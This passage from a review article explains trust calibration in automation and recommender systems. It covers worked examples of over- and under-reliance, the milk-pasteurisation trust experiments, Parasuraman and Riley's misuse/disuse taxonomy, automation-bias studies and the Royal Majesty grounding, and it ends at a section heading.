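# Trust calibration: how over-trust and under-trust of a recommender system lead to errors of interpretation and decision

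## What calibrated trust is and why both errors cost

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a machine matches how well the machine performs the task at hand. The idea dates from research on operators and automation in the 1980s, and it now covers medical software, risk scores, navigation aids and language models. A person still has to decide what to do with a suggestion from a system that is often right and sometimes wrong. Over-trust leads people to accept the system's mistakes, and under-trust leads them to reject good advice.

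A recommender system, broadly defined, is any system that proposes an item, a reading of evidence or an action that a person may accept or reject. These proposals include product suggestions in an online shop, fraud alerts on bank transactions and prompts to send a patient for screening. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* ("data-generating process", the mechanism that produces a message), point out that such messages name an action or a likely state of affairs without giving its probability. The person has to estimate the probability, and their estimate depends on their trust in the system.

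Much of the later literature takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Trustworthiness is how capable and reliable the agent is for the task, while reliance is the behaviour of going along with what the system recommends or does. Trust and reliance do not always occur together. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because she has no time to engage it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) mentions the reverse case, in which a person has little trust in a system but has to rely on it.

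Over-trust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of them. In their example of over-trust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In their example of under-trust, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. The field's older terms for such behaviour are misuse and disuse. When advice comes as separate recommendations, researchers call accepting a wrong one over-reliance and rejecting a right one under-reliance. These terms describe the outcomes of single cases, so they do not always match the person's level of trust. Someone can trust a system exactly as much as it deserves and still accept some wrong recommendations.

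Calibration is a match between trust and a system's trustworthiness, so no level of trust is good in itself. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should stop simply trying to raise trust, and their guide to one trust questionnaire treats the answer "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible over-trust. That is a reasonable warning, but their respondents had only watched short videos about police face recognition or biometric payment, and without a figure for how well those systems work, nobody can tell whether the respondents trusted them too much. In automation research, as *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) recounts, trust also counts as calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A person who trusts a good system because of its polished screen is right by luck, and will go on trusting it if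 it gets worse.

"Calibration" also has a narrower use. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, apply the term to a person's choice to accept or override a particular recommendation. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on lawyers' use of AI, defines calibration as the match between confidence and capability, and treats the choice to accept or override an output as a separate reliance decision. This distinction is useful because a person whose confidence matches the system's capability can still make many wrong choices about individual recommendations.

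### A hundred two-way choices

Cancro and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a hearing examiner who would grant an inmate parole when the software recommends refusal. Suppose a person faces 100 such choices between two options, each with one right answer. The system gets 80 right and the person, judging alone, gets 70. Assume also that their mistakes are independent, meaning the system is equally accurate whether the person is right or wrong. Both are then right in 56 cases (0.8 × 0.7 × 100), and the other combinations are calculated the same way. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a weaker system.

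| Out of 100 cases | System right in 80 | System right in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 42 |
| Only the system right | 24 | 18 |
| Only the person right | 14 | 28 |
| Neither right | 6 | 12 |
| Correct if the person always accepts | 80 | 60 |
| Correct if the person always ignores | 70 | 70 |
| Correct if the person picks the right party at every disagreement | 94 | 88 |

With only two possible answers, "neither right" means that both gave the same wrong answer, so choosing between them cannot help. The choice therefore matters only in the 38 cases where they disagree. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance only over disagreements.

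*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes the two extremes, always accepting and always ignoring the system's recommendations, as blind acceptance and blanket rejection. Compared with the ceiling of 94, blind acceptance loses the 14 cases in which only the person was right, and blanket rejection loses the 24 in which only the system was right. With the weaker system, blind acceptance loses 28 cases and blanket rejection loses 18. Whether over-trust or under-trust is worse therefore depends on whether the person or the system is better at the task.

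Suppose two people use the stronger system. One believes that it never errs, follows it in all 38 disagreements and gets 80 cases right. The other knows that it is right in exactly 80 cases out of 100 and that she alone is right in 70. If she knows nothing else, her best rule is also to follow it every time, so she also gets 80 right. Her trust matches the system's average accuracy, but she makes the same 14 errors in the disagreements because the average does not show which recommendations are wrong. If she followed the system in only 24 of the 38 disagreements, the number in which it is right, but chose them at random, she would expect only about 76 correct answers.

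Cancro and colleagues point out that a user who knows that a system scored 99% in testing still cannot tell whether the current case is the one in a hundred that it gets wrong, or even whether the case resembles those in the test.

To recover any of the 14 errors, a person needs information that varies from case to case. Suppose the system handles 50 of the 100 cases well (48 right) and the other 50 badly (32 right), while the person gets 35 right in each group. The totals in the stronger-system example stay the same. A person who can tell the two groups apart, and follows the system only on the first, gets 48 plus 35, or 83 right. That is three more than they would get by always following the system, but 11 fewer than the 94 they would get with perfect judgement at every disagreement. Lee and See use the terms resolution and specificity for trust that discriminates in this way.

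Some evidence suggests that people lose most through errors in this kind of discrimination. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which participants answered questions from the American law-school admission test with AI advice. The participants followed the AI more often than was best, but this lowered their scores only slightly. Most of the lost score came from following it on the wrong questions. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), on explainable AI, accordingly defines the aim as recognising reliable and unreliable situations, rather than raising or lowering average trust. According to *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026), research on decision support has mostly explained how users come to trust a system, and has offered less on whether a given recommendation deserves reliance.

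Matching trust to the system's average performance still helps. If an update takes the system from 80 right answers to 60, a person who gets 70 right on her own will fall to 60 unless her trust falls too and she stops accepting its recommendations.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far every error has counted the same. At a disagreement, the stronger system is right with probability 24/38, or 63%, so a person who wants as many correct answers as possible should follow it. But suppose wrongly following the system does three times as much harm as wrongly overriding it. If *p* is the probability that the system is right at a disagreement, the expected harm is 3 × (1 − *p*) from following and *p* from overriding. Following does less expected harm only when *p* is above 3/4, so at 63% the person should override.

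A person who follows the system in all 38 disagreements loses 14 × 3 = 42 units, while one who overrides it every time loses 24. The person who overrides is better off, despite ending with 70 correct answers instead of 80.

Medical statisticians use the same rule to judge whether a prediction model is good enough to act on. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, which means he treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* does the reverse calculation, from a harm ratio of 4 to 1 to a threshold of 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. The threshold is low because an unnecessary biopsy is the smaller harm. It rises to 75% in the example of the 38 disagreements, where wrongly following the recommender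 is the larger harm.

With unequal stakes, the two people who scored 80 each no longer do equally well. The one who believes the system infallible keeps following it and incurs a penalty of 42. The one who knows its true accuracy works out the 63%, overrides, and incurs 24. A person who distrusts the system completely also incurs 24, but only because overriding happens to be the better choice at these stakes. If wrongly overriding were the mistake with three times the penalty, the threshold for following would drop to 25%, and her penalty would be 72, compared with 14 for someone who followed the system.

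Over-trust and under-trust also both cause harm outside arithmetic. Cancro and colleagues note that poor calibration may matter little for a film recommendation, but they also describe a Royal Air Force jet that operators shot down after trusting the targeting system of a Patriot missile battery. As an example of under-trust, they cite a counterfactual estimate that judges would have cut pre-trial detention by 41.9%, with no increase in crime, if they had agreed with an algorithm about which defendants would fail to appear in court.

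### Misreading the evidence

A decision error is a wrong choice about what to do, such as wrongly accepting or overriding a recommendation. An interpretation error comes earlier and is a wrong belief about what the evidence shows. The role of trust is easy to see using odds. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of something mean a probability of 75%, and to combine independent pieces of evidence, one multiplies the odds by the weight of each piece.

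Suppose a physician initially thinks a patient is as likely as not to have an infection. Her examination counts 3 to 1 against it. A recommender that is 80% accurate then reports that the infection is present. Such a system gives that report for 80% of patients who have the infection and 20% of those who do not, so the report counts 4 to 1 in favour. The combined odds are 4 to 3 in favour, a probability of 57%. If the physician believes the recommender is 95% accurate, she weighs its report at 19 to 1 and reaches odds of 19 to 3, or 86%. If she ignores the report, she stays at 25%. The three estimates differ only because of how much she trusts the recommender.

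Whether a misreading does harm depends on the threshold for acting. If treatment is worthwhile above 50%, the physicians at 57% and 86% both treat, and the exaggerated belief does no harm on this occasion, but the physician at 25% wrongly withholds treatment. If treatment is worthwhile only above 75%, the over-trusting physician treats when she should not, while the under-trusting one is right to withhold treatment even though her estimate is too low. An observer who records only the decisions will therefore miss some interpretation errors.

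The weight of 4 to 1 rests on two assumptions. One is that the recommender is equally accurate in both directions. Kovach and colleagues tested an AI that judged from photographs whether people were over or under 21. It was right 76.3% of the time overall, but that figure doesn't show that its two verdicts carry different weights. It gave the verdict "over 21" for 82.5% of those who were over 21 and for 30% of those who were under, so that verdict counts 2.75 to 1. Its verdict of "under 21" counts 4 to 1.

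The other assumption is that the person and the system make mistakes independently. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats the machine's advice as separate from what she already knows when the two partly rest on the same facts. A physician may not realise that the recommendation already takes account of a test result, and so count the result twice. In the model, an informative recommendation can then make her decisions worse than no recommendation, even if she knows exactly how accurate the system is. Overlap also reduces the best possible result in the example of the hundred cases. Suppose the system is still right in 80 and the person in 70, but they err together more often, so that both are right in 65, only the system in 15, only the person in 5 and neither in 15. Choosing correctly at every disagreement would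 now give 85 correct answers, compared with 94 if their mistakes were independent.

An experiment by Kovach and colleagues examined how people weigh such advice, recording their beliefs as well as their answers. Each of 377 participants in the United States looked at 160 photographs, stated the probability that the person shown was over 21, saw the AI's verdict, and could then revise their estimate. If a probability above 50% counts as the answer "over", participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it. They would have done about ten points better by adopting the AI's verdict every time. On average they estimated the AI's accuracy at 67% or 68%, well below the true figure. The experimenters told half of the participants the AI's real accuracy, but that half ended up no more accurate than the rest.

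Participants' beliefs were less consistent than this apparent under-trust suggests. Among those who were nearly sure that the person was under 21, a contrary verdict raised the average probability they gave to "21 or older" from 2.5% to 31.8%. With a weight of 2.75 to 1, and assuming independence, it should have risen to about 7%. Participants who started between 40% and 50% moved by only 8 points, when the same rule would have moved them by about 24. By this standard, they gave the advice too much weight when it contradicted a firm opinion and too little when they were unsure. The standard is debatable, since half of them did not know the AI's rates, and people who are often wrong have some reason to doubt their own certainty. Even after the large shift, the average belief stayed on the "under 21" side, so a big change in interpretation need not change the answer.

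People can also hold a good enough belief and act poorly on it. Fogliato and colleagues gave participants AI advice and asked them to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, both as a percentage and as a yes or no. The participants did not convert their percentages into yes-or-no answers in a uniform way. Guo and colleagues scored both tasks on the same payoff scale and found that the participants did better with the percentages.

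## The first experiments on trust in machines, 1987 to 1996

The first experiments on trust in machines grew out of industrial control rooms. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes process plants where fluids flow between large vessels while operators in a central room watch measured signals and control the valves and pumps. Over several decades, automatic controllers took on more of this work, and the operators became supervisors who started the process, watched it and adjusted it when necessary.

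Bainbridge (1983) described the tasks left to the operators of automated plants. They had to check that the automatic system was working correctly and, if it was not, call a more experienced colleague or take over themselves. Taking over needs manual skill, and diagnosing the fault needs a different, mental skill. The operator also has to judge when to take over. If she waits too long, a failing controller may spoil the product, and if she acts too soon, she may do worse by hand than the controller would have done. She may not find out quickly which mistake she has made, because a control action in such plants can take many minutes or hours to have most of its effect.

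Lee and See credit Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with suggesting that trust guides this choice. From 1975 he argued that trust might mediate between people and automation as it does between people. In 1987 Bonnie Muir wrote, in a passage that Cancro and colleagues quote, that the operator supervising a machine must learn to match his trust to the machine's trustworthiness, and then use the machine accordingly.

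In 1994, Muir proposed a model of where such trust might come from. She took its main parts, predictability, dependability and faith, from research by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna on close personal relationships. Predictability is how consistently the machine behaves in a given situation. Dependability is how far the operator can rely on the machine as a whole. Faith is the expectation that the machine will also cope with situations the operator has not yet seen. Muir expected trust to rest first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith, because people see what a machine does before they judge its general character, and only later extend that judgment to unfamiliar situations. She took the distinction between expecting competence and expecting responsibility from another theorist, Barber.

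### The simulated milk plant

Muir and her colleague Neville Moray tested the model on a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee reprogrammed the simulation for a replication and describes it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it on to a heater. A valve then sends milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius to the output vat, discards hotter milk as burnt, and returns cooler milk to the main vat.

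The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible. She always sets the heater's steam by hand, but for the pump she can either type in a target flow rate or switch to an automatic mode that matches the pump's rate to the flow of milk into the plant. The time she spends in automatic mode is a measure of her reliance on it. In the replication, operators also had to keep about 500 litres in the main vat, and the plant shut down if the vat ran dry.

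The experimenters introduced control faults, which made the pump deliver the wrong amount, and display faults, which made the screen show the wrong rate. In Jieun Lee's version, the pump either delivered the requested rate, delivered 10% too much every time, or varied at random around the request. The display was either accurate, always 10% too high, or randomly wrong. Combining these settings gave nine plants, and each operator ran each plant four times. After every run, the operators marked a 100-millimetre line to show how much they trusted the pump, how predictable it was, how far they could count on it to do its job, and how well it would cope with other conditions in future.

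The design separates faults in the machine from faults in its display. When only the display is faulty, an operator who believes it makes an interpretation error and may then adjust a pump that was delivering the right amount.

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, found that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. This reaction may be reasonable, since a harmless fault can be an early sign of a harmful one. But it does harm if the operator switches to manual control and produces less milk than the flawed controller would have.

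Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large constant one. With the settings of Jieun Lee's plant, for example, an operator who wants 100 litres from a pump that always delivers 10% too much can ask for about 91. The operator can't correct for random errors this way, even though about 95% of them are within 4% of the target. The pump with the larger fault may therefore be more trustworthy for the operator's purposes, as long as she has worked out what the fault is.

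When operators lost trust in one function of an automatic component, they also trusted another function of the same component less, but they did not lose trust in an independent component of the same plant. This is a rough version of the discrimination that Lee and See call specificity. Trusting the second function less makes sense if the two functions share parts that could fail together. Otherwise, operators reject a working function because they distrust the other one.

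Muir and Moray also found that operators used automation when they trusted it and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. The operators monitored trusted automation less. This leaves more attention for other tasks, but it also makes operators less likely to notice the faults that should lower their trust. Lee and See suggest that trust can therefore keep growing despite occasional faults.

### The disputed order of predictability, dependability and faith

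Muir and Moray found that operators' ratings of faith best predicted their overall trust at the start, followed by dependability and finally predictability. Muir had expected the reverse order. Lee and See's explanation is that the operators had read a description of the controller's purpose before they had seen much of its performance, so they had little else to base their early trust on. Shoshana Zuboff's field study of workers adapting to new technology had found a progression closer to Muir's prediction, from trial and error through understanding to a leap of faith.

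Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting human-machine trust* and found neither order. Dependability was the best predictor of overall trust throughout. Jieun Lee's thesis gives the percentage of the variation in overall trust that each rating predicts on its own.

| When operators gave the ratings | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 42% | 90% | 45% |
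| After the first training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| After the last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
| After the last run with no faults in pump or display | 69% | 90% | 52% |

Only twelve students took part, all of them men in Japan, and the analysis left out three who let the main vat run dry. Some of the ratings overlapped so much that a statistical model could not cleanly separate their effects. The wording may also have made dependability look like a better predictor of trust, since asking whether someone can count on a pump is close to asking whether they trust it. A later experiment by Jieun Lee, with a gender-balanced group of engineering students, again found that dependability predicted trust best at most points.

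Operators in the replication left the pump in automatic mode 63.9% of the time, compared with 11.67% in the original experiment. Jieun Lee suggests that people had become more used to automation since the 1980s, and that the students found manual control difficult and lacked confidence in it. Nine of the twelve noticed that something was wrong but could not tell control faults from display faults. Random display errors still lowered their average trust from about 83 to 75 out of 100.

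The experiments therefore don't settle the order in which the three bases of trust develop. The order matters in practice because, if early trust rests on faith, a new user's calibration depends on how honestly the makers describe the machine.

### How trust falls and recovers

Moray and John Lee, who later co-wrote the Lee and See review, used a pasteurisation plant to follow trust over time. In their 1992 experiment, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared. Trust began to recover while the fault continued, as operators learned to work around it, but did not return to its earlier level. The effects of a temporary fault also lasted for several more trials.

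Lee and Moray described these changes with a time-series model, which predicts a value partly from earlier values. After a fault, trust shows the largest change at once and smaller changes later. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, express the same inertia in a simple equation. Leaving out random variation, it is

*T*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) × *T*(*n* − 1) + *s* × *B*(*n*)

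Here *T* is trust, *B* is the operator's current belief about the machine's capability, *n* counts the steps, and *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly trust follows belief. Suppose an operator's trust is 80 out of 100 when a fault lowers the machine's capability to 40, and she recognises this immediately. If *s* is 0.25, each step closes a quarter of the gap between her trust and her belief, so her trust falls to 70, then 62.5, then about 57. If an engineer then restores the machine's capability to 80, three more steps raise her trust only to about 70.

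She over-trusts the machine after the fault begins and under-trusts it after the repair, even though her beliefs are correct at every step. A larger *s* would shorten both periods, but it would also make her trust overreact to chance errors. Some inertia is sensible when a long record is better evidence of a machine's reliability than its latest result.

### Trust compared with confidence in one's own skill

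The operators' choice between manual and automatic control depended on their self-confidence as well as their trust. Lee and Moray (1994) found that operators tended towards manual control when they had little trust in the automation and high confidence in their own ability to run the plant. Those with low self-confidence were more inclined to use the automatic controllers. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias in a model that accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. These percentages are for the whole model, so they do not show how much trust contributed by itself.

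An operator can therefore judge a machine's accuracy correctly and still make the wrong decision about whether to rely on it. Take the earlier example of a system that is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a person who is right in 70. Suppose she knows the system's accuracy but believes that she would get 90 right alone. Given those beliefs, it makes sense for her to ignore the system, but she then gets 70 right instead of 80. This is disuse without under-trust, and telling her more about the system's accuracy won't help, because she is wrong about her own. Later researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs better, and excess self-confidence can cause it.

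An experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, which Lee and See describe, isolates this bias unusually well. The automation's performance was based on the participants' own behaviour, so it was exactly as good as they were, yet they had more confidence in themselves. The bias is harder to establish in other comparisons. For instance, errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. The drivers in the familiar city had more self-confidence, but they also had better reason for it because they knew the city.

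In Gao and Lee's model, a decision to take over can become permanent. Operators switch to automatic control when their preference for it rises above an upper threshold, and to manual control when it falls below a lower one. Between the thresholds, they keep their current mode. Two operators with the same trust and self-confidence can therefore behave differently because one had a bad experience earlier.

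After an operator stops using the automation, her belief about it depends on whether she can still see how it performs. An air traffic controller can watch a radar system's output without accepting it, and can notice when it improves, but the user of a photocopier learns how well its automatic sorter works only by using it. In the model, an operator who stops using automation like the sorter gets no new evidence, and her belief drifts back towards her initial one. If that was unfavourable, she will not start using the automation again after it is repaired. Lee and See suggest that this lack of evidence may be one reason why trust did not fully recover in the 1992 experiment.

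### Machines and human partners

Muir had borrowed her model from human relationships, which raised the question of whether people trust a machine as they trust a colleague. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, compared the two kinds of trust in an experiment with a pasteurisation plant, where participants could hand over control of the pump. In one condition they handed it to an automatic controller. In the other they believed they were handing it to another operator, but the same automatic controller ran the pump.

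Trust fell quickly in both conditions when the partner's performance declined. Participants delegated more to a partner they trusted, whether they thought it was a person or a machine, but the link was stronger for the machine. In a second experiment, participants who thought their supposed human partner would see them as untrustworthy were more likely to hand over control of the pump. This effect did not appear with the automatic controller.

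Lewandowsky and colleagues suggested that operators may feel solely responsible for the result when they work with a machine, but feel that they share responsibility when they work with a person. Their finding also implies that someone who judges a coworker's skill correctly may still delegate too much or too little because she misjudges what the coworker thinks of her.

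## Use, misuse, disuse and abuse: Parasuraman and Riley, 1997

The milk plant experiments examined an operator's choice between doing a job by hand and leaving it to a controller. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) reviewed broader evidence from aviation, manufacturing, ground transport and medicine, and held the people who design and install automation partly responsible for bad choices. Raja Parasuraman worked at the Catholic University of America and Victor Riley at Honeywell. They grouped the evidence under four terms: use, misuse, disuse and abuse.

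Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Trust, workload and risk influence it, but Parasuraman and Riley thought it was hard to predict because these factors interact and people differ widely. *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, a 2026 summary of the paper, gives some examples. In two studies, people's attitudes to automation were unrelated to how much they relied on it. Operators say they turn to automation when they are busy, but making a laboratory task harder often doesn't change how much they use it. Deciding whether and how to use an aid also takes effort, which can deter people from using one that would have helped them.

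Misuse is over-reliance on automation. An operator may miss a failure because she has stopped watching, or follow the machine's output without weighing other evidence. Parasuraman and Riley attribute poor monitoring to workload, to how reliable and consistent the automation is, and to how clearly it displays its state. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and they name false alarms as a common cause.

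Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine does not do. The 2026 summary mentions an aircraft sensor that detects weight on the wheels and can block a pilot's action when the sensor fails. It also mentions a transit railway whose managers prohibited manual control in bad weather, a policy that contributed to a collision.

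Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse. An operator whose only remaining task is to watch a machine that seldom fails is likely to watch it badly, which is misuse. If the designer sets the machine's alarm to go off at the slightest sign of trouble, the operator may learn to ignore the alarm, which is disuse. In both cases, an earlier decision by someone else made the operator's mistake likely.

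### Monitoring a machine that rarely fails

Some of the evidence on misuse came from Parasuraman's own laboratory. Pilots and investigators already used "complacency" to mean checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied its effect on performance and described their results as the first empirical evidence of that effect.

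Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine detected only some of the malfunctions, so participants had to catch the rest. The share it detected stayed constant at a low or high level for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

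After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures than those with the changing one. High reliability can't be the whole explanation, because the constant routine performed poorly for some of them. Perhaps changes in performance remind people to keep looking, which a steady record doesn't do, even if it is bad.

Participants' other tasks also affected how well they detected failures. When they only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, and changes in the routine's reliability made no difference. According to the 2026 summary, participants detected over 70% of engine malfunctions when they did all the monitoring themselves, but far fewer when the routine monitored the engines and they had other work.

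### Errors of omission and commission

Researchers associate two errors with automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence. In an error of omission, a person fails to respond to a problem because the machine did not alert her to it. In an error of commission, she follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite contradictory evidence.

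In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested for both. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

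The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Participants followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong instructions, and 23.1% followed all six.

On the remaining 88 events the aid worked properly, and its users gave 83.03 correct responses, compared with 71.85 for participants without it. Over all 100 events, the aid's users gave 88.67 correct responses and the others 83.68. By these figures, participants without the aid did better only on the events it handled badly, although the abstract of the published article says that they outperformed those with it. Skitka's totals add up only if the unaided participants are counted as correct on all six events where the aid gave wrong instructions,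 even though they never received those instructions, so the aid's true advantage was probably a little larger.

The aid produced about 11.2 more correct responses where it worked and about 6.2 fewer where it did not. If each of the added errors did more than 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the aid would do more harm than good. A designer who looked only at total accuracy would miss this.

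In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested whether a second crew member would catch the errors. Pairs did no better than people working alone. Overall, participants averaged 1.85 errors of omission and 3.25 of commission, out of six possible of each kind. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference either. Participants who had learned about both kinds of error beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59, against 3.84 after ordinary training), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

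### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Both errors appear in the case of the Royal Majesty, the cruise ship that Lee and See use as an example of over-trust. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, held hearings, examined the ship's records and reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

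The ship left Bermuda for Boston on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and ignores wind and current. It chirped for a total of one second and displayed the codes "SOL" and "DR" on a screen three inches high. The officers knew what the codes meant, but none of them noticed the change. The autopilot was not programmed to detect it either, so it kept steering by the wrong positions.

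Wind and sea pushed the ship west for more than 34 hours, by the NTSB's count, until it ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers had relied on an alarm to warn them of bad position data. It compared the GPS position with one that the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning, and sounded if the two differed by more than 200 metres. The alarm had worked during earlier GPS trouble. This time both positions came from the same speed and heading data, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so this check was not independent of the GPS either. The ship had a separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, which showed the correct position at the site of the grounding,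 but the officers treated it as a backup.

On the second evening, the false position also affected how the officers read other evidence. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes and assumed it was that buoy, but it was probably another one, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track and he thought the radar might have failed to pick the buoy up. Lookouts then reported red lights that ships in the lanes do not normally see, and later blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged both reports but took no action.

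These are interpretation errors in the strict sense. People who trust one source enough can make almost any other observation fit it. Here, the radar target seemed to confirm the display, and the missing buoy seemed to be a fault in the radar.

NTSB's finding of probable cause included the officers' over-reliance on automation, the second officer's failure to act, the cruise line's failure to train its officers, and faults in the system's design and procedures. NTSB suggested that the officers may have thought a second source unnecessary after three and a half years of reliable GPS. According to its *Safety Recommendation* (1997), the autopilot's manufacturer offered classroom and simulator training, but the ship's owner had not bought any. The case fits Parasuraman and Riley's claim that abuse leads to misuse. The officers' job had become monitoring the automation, and nobody had taught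 them how it could fail. Still, ordinary seamanship would have saved the ship that evening, because the officers could have acted on the lookouts' reports without understanding the GPS receiver.

### False alarms and base rates

Disuse can begin with a detector that works well. Suppose a system screens 100,000 cases, of which 100 are real events, such as a fault or a fraud. It detects 99% of the real events and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other cases. It will then give 99 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones (5% of 99,900), so only about 2% of its 5,094 alerts are real.

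The reason is that the base rate, the share of cases in which the event occurs, is low. A small error rate across the many ordinary cases produces far more alerts than a high detection rate across the few real ones. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who ignore the base rate when they choose an alarm's threshold, the point at which it goes off. The table shows the same detector with a stricter threshold, assumed to lower detection to 90% and false alarms to 1%, and with a higher base rate.

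| In 100,000 cases | 100 real events | 100 real events, stricter threshold | 10,000 real events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 5,094 | 1,089 | 14,400 |
| Real alerts | 99 | 90 | 9,900 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 2% | 8% | 69% |
| Real events with no alert | 1 | 10 | 100 |

An operator who sees about 50 false alarms for every real one has good reason to doubt any single alert. But if she ignores them all, she misses the 99 out of 100 real events that the alerts would have caught. Checking every alert means making 4,995 unnecessary checks to catch those 99 events, which is worthwhile if missing an event does more than about 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary check. Checking is clearly worthwhile for aircraft engine fires, but it may not be for minor billing errors.

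Her likely response also affects which threshold is best. If operators respond to every alert, the original setting catches nine more events than the stricter one. But if they ignore half of the original setting's alerts at random, they will catch only about 50 events, compared with 90 if they respond to every alert under the stricter setting. To match that 90, they would have to respond to at least 91% of the original setting's alerts. A designer can't assume a response rate that high because, according to the 2026 summary, operators who have had too many false alarms ignore alerts, respond more slowly or physically disable the alarm.

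### Alerts, silence and the 70% figure

In the original example, the system stays silent in 94,906 cases and misses a real event in only one of them. An operator would be right to doubt each alert and to relax when there is none. A single rating of her trust in the system would hide this difference.

Joachim Meyer separated the two responses in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004). He called acting on an alert "compliance" and taking no precautions when there is no alert "reliance", a narrower meaning than usual. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because they make alerts less believable. Missed events should mainly reduce reliance, because operators learn that they have to watch for problems themselves. The officers of the Royal Majesty relied too much on the absence of an alert, while people who disconnect a noisy alarm trust its alerts too little.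 In practice, one response may affect the other. Muir and Moray's operators, for example, extended their distrust of one function of a component to its other functions.

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined results from earlier experiments and estimated that an aid stops being useful at about 70% reliability. Below that level, people with the aid tended to perform worse than people without one. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75% and adds that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it. An aid that is more reliable than the person improves performance, but by less than if the person accepted all its advice.

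The 70% figure is an average over particular tasks and participants. An aid that is right 65% of the time may still help someone who would be right only 55% of the time alone, while one that is right 85% of the time can worsen the decisions of an expert who follows it uncritically. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to whether to act on an alert when the event is rare. The detector in the base-rate example is right in 95,004 of 100,000 cases, or 95%, well above 70%, yet 98% of its alerts are false.

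Disuse also occurs without frequent false alarms. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants repeatedly chose between two answers with help from an aid that gave its own answer and an estimate of its certainty each time. The aid was sensitive enough to be right about 93% of the time if its error rates were equal in both directions. But participants combined its advice with their own judgement so inefficiently that they gained much less from it than pairs of people gained from each other.

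### Whether over-reliance means over-trust

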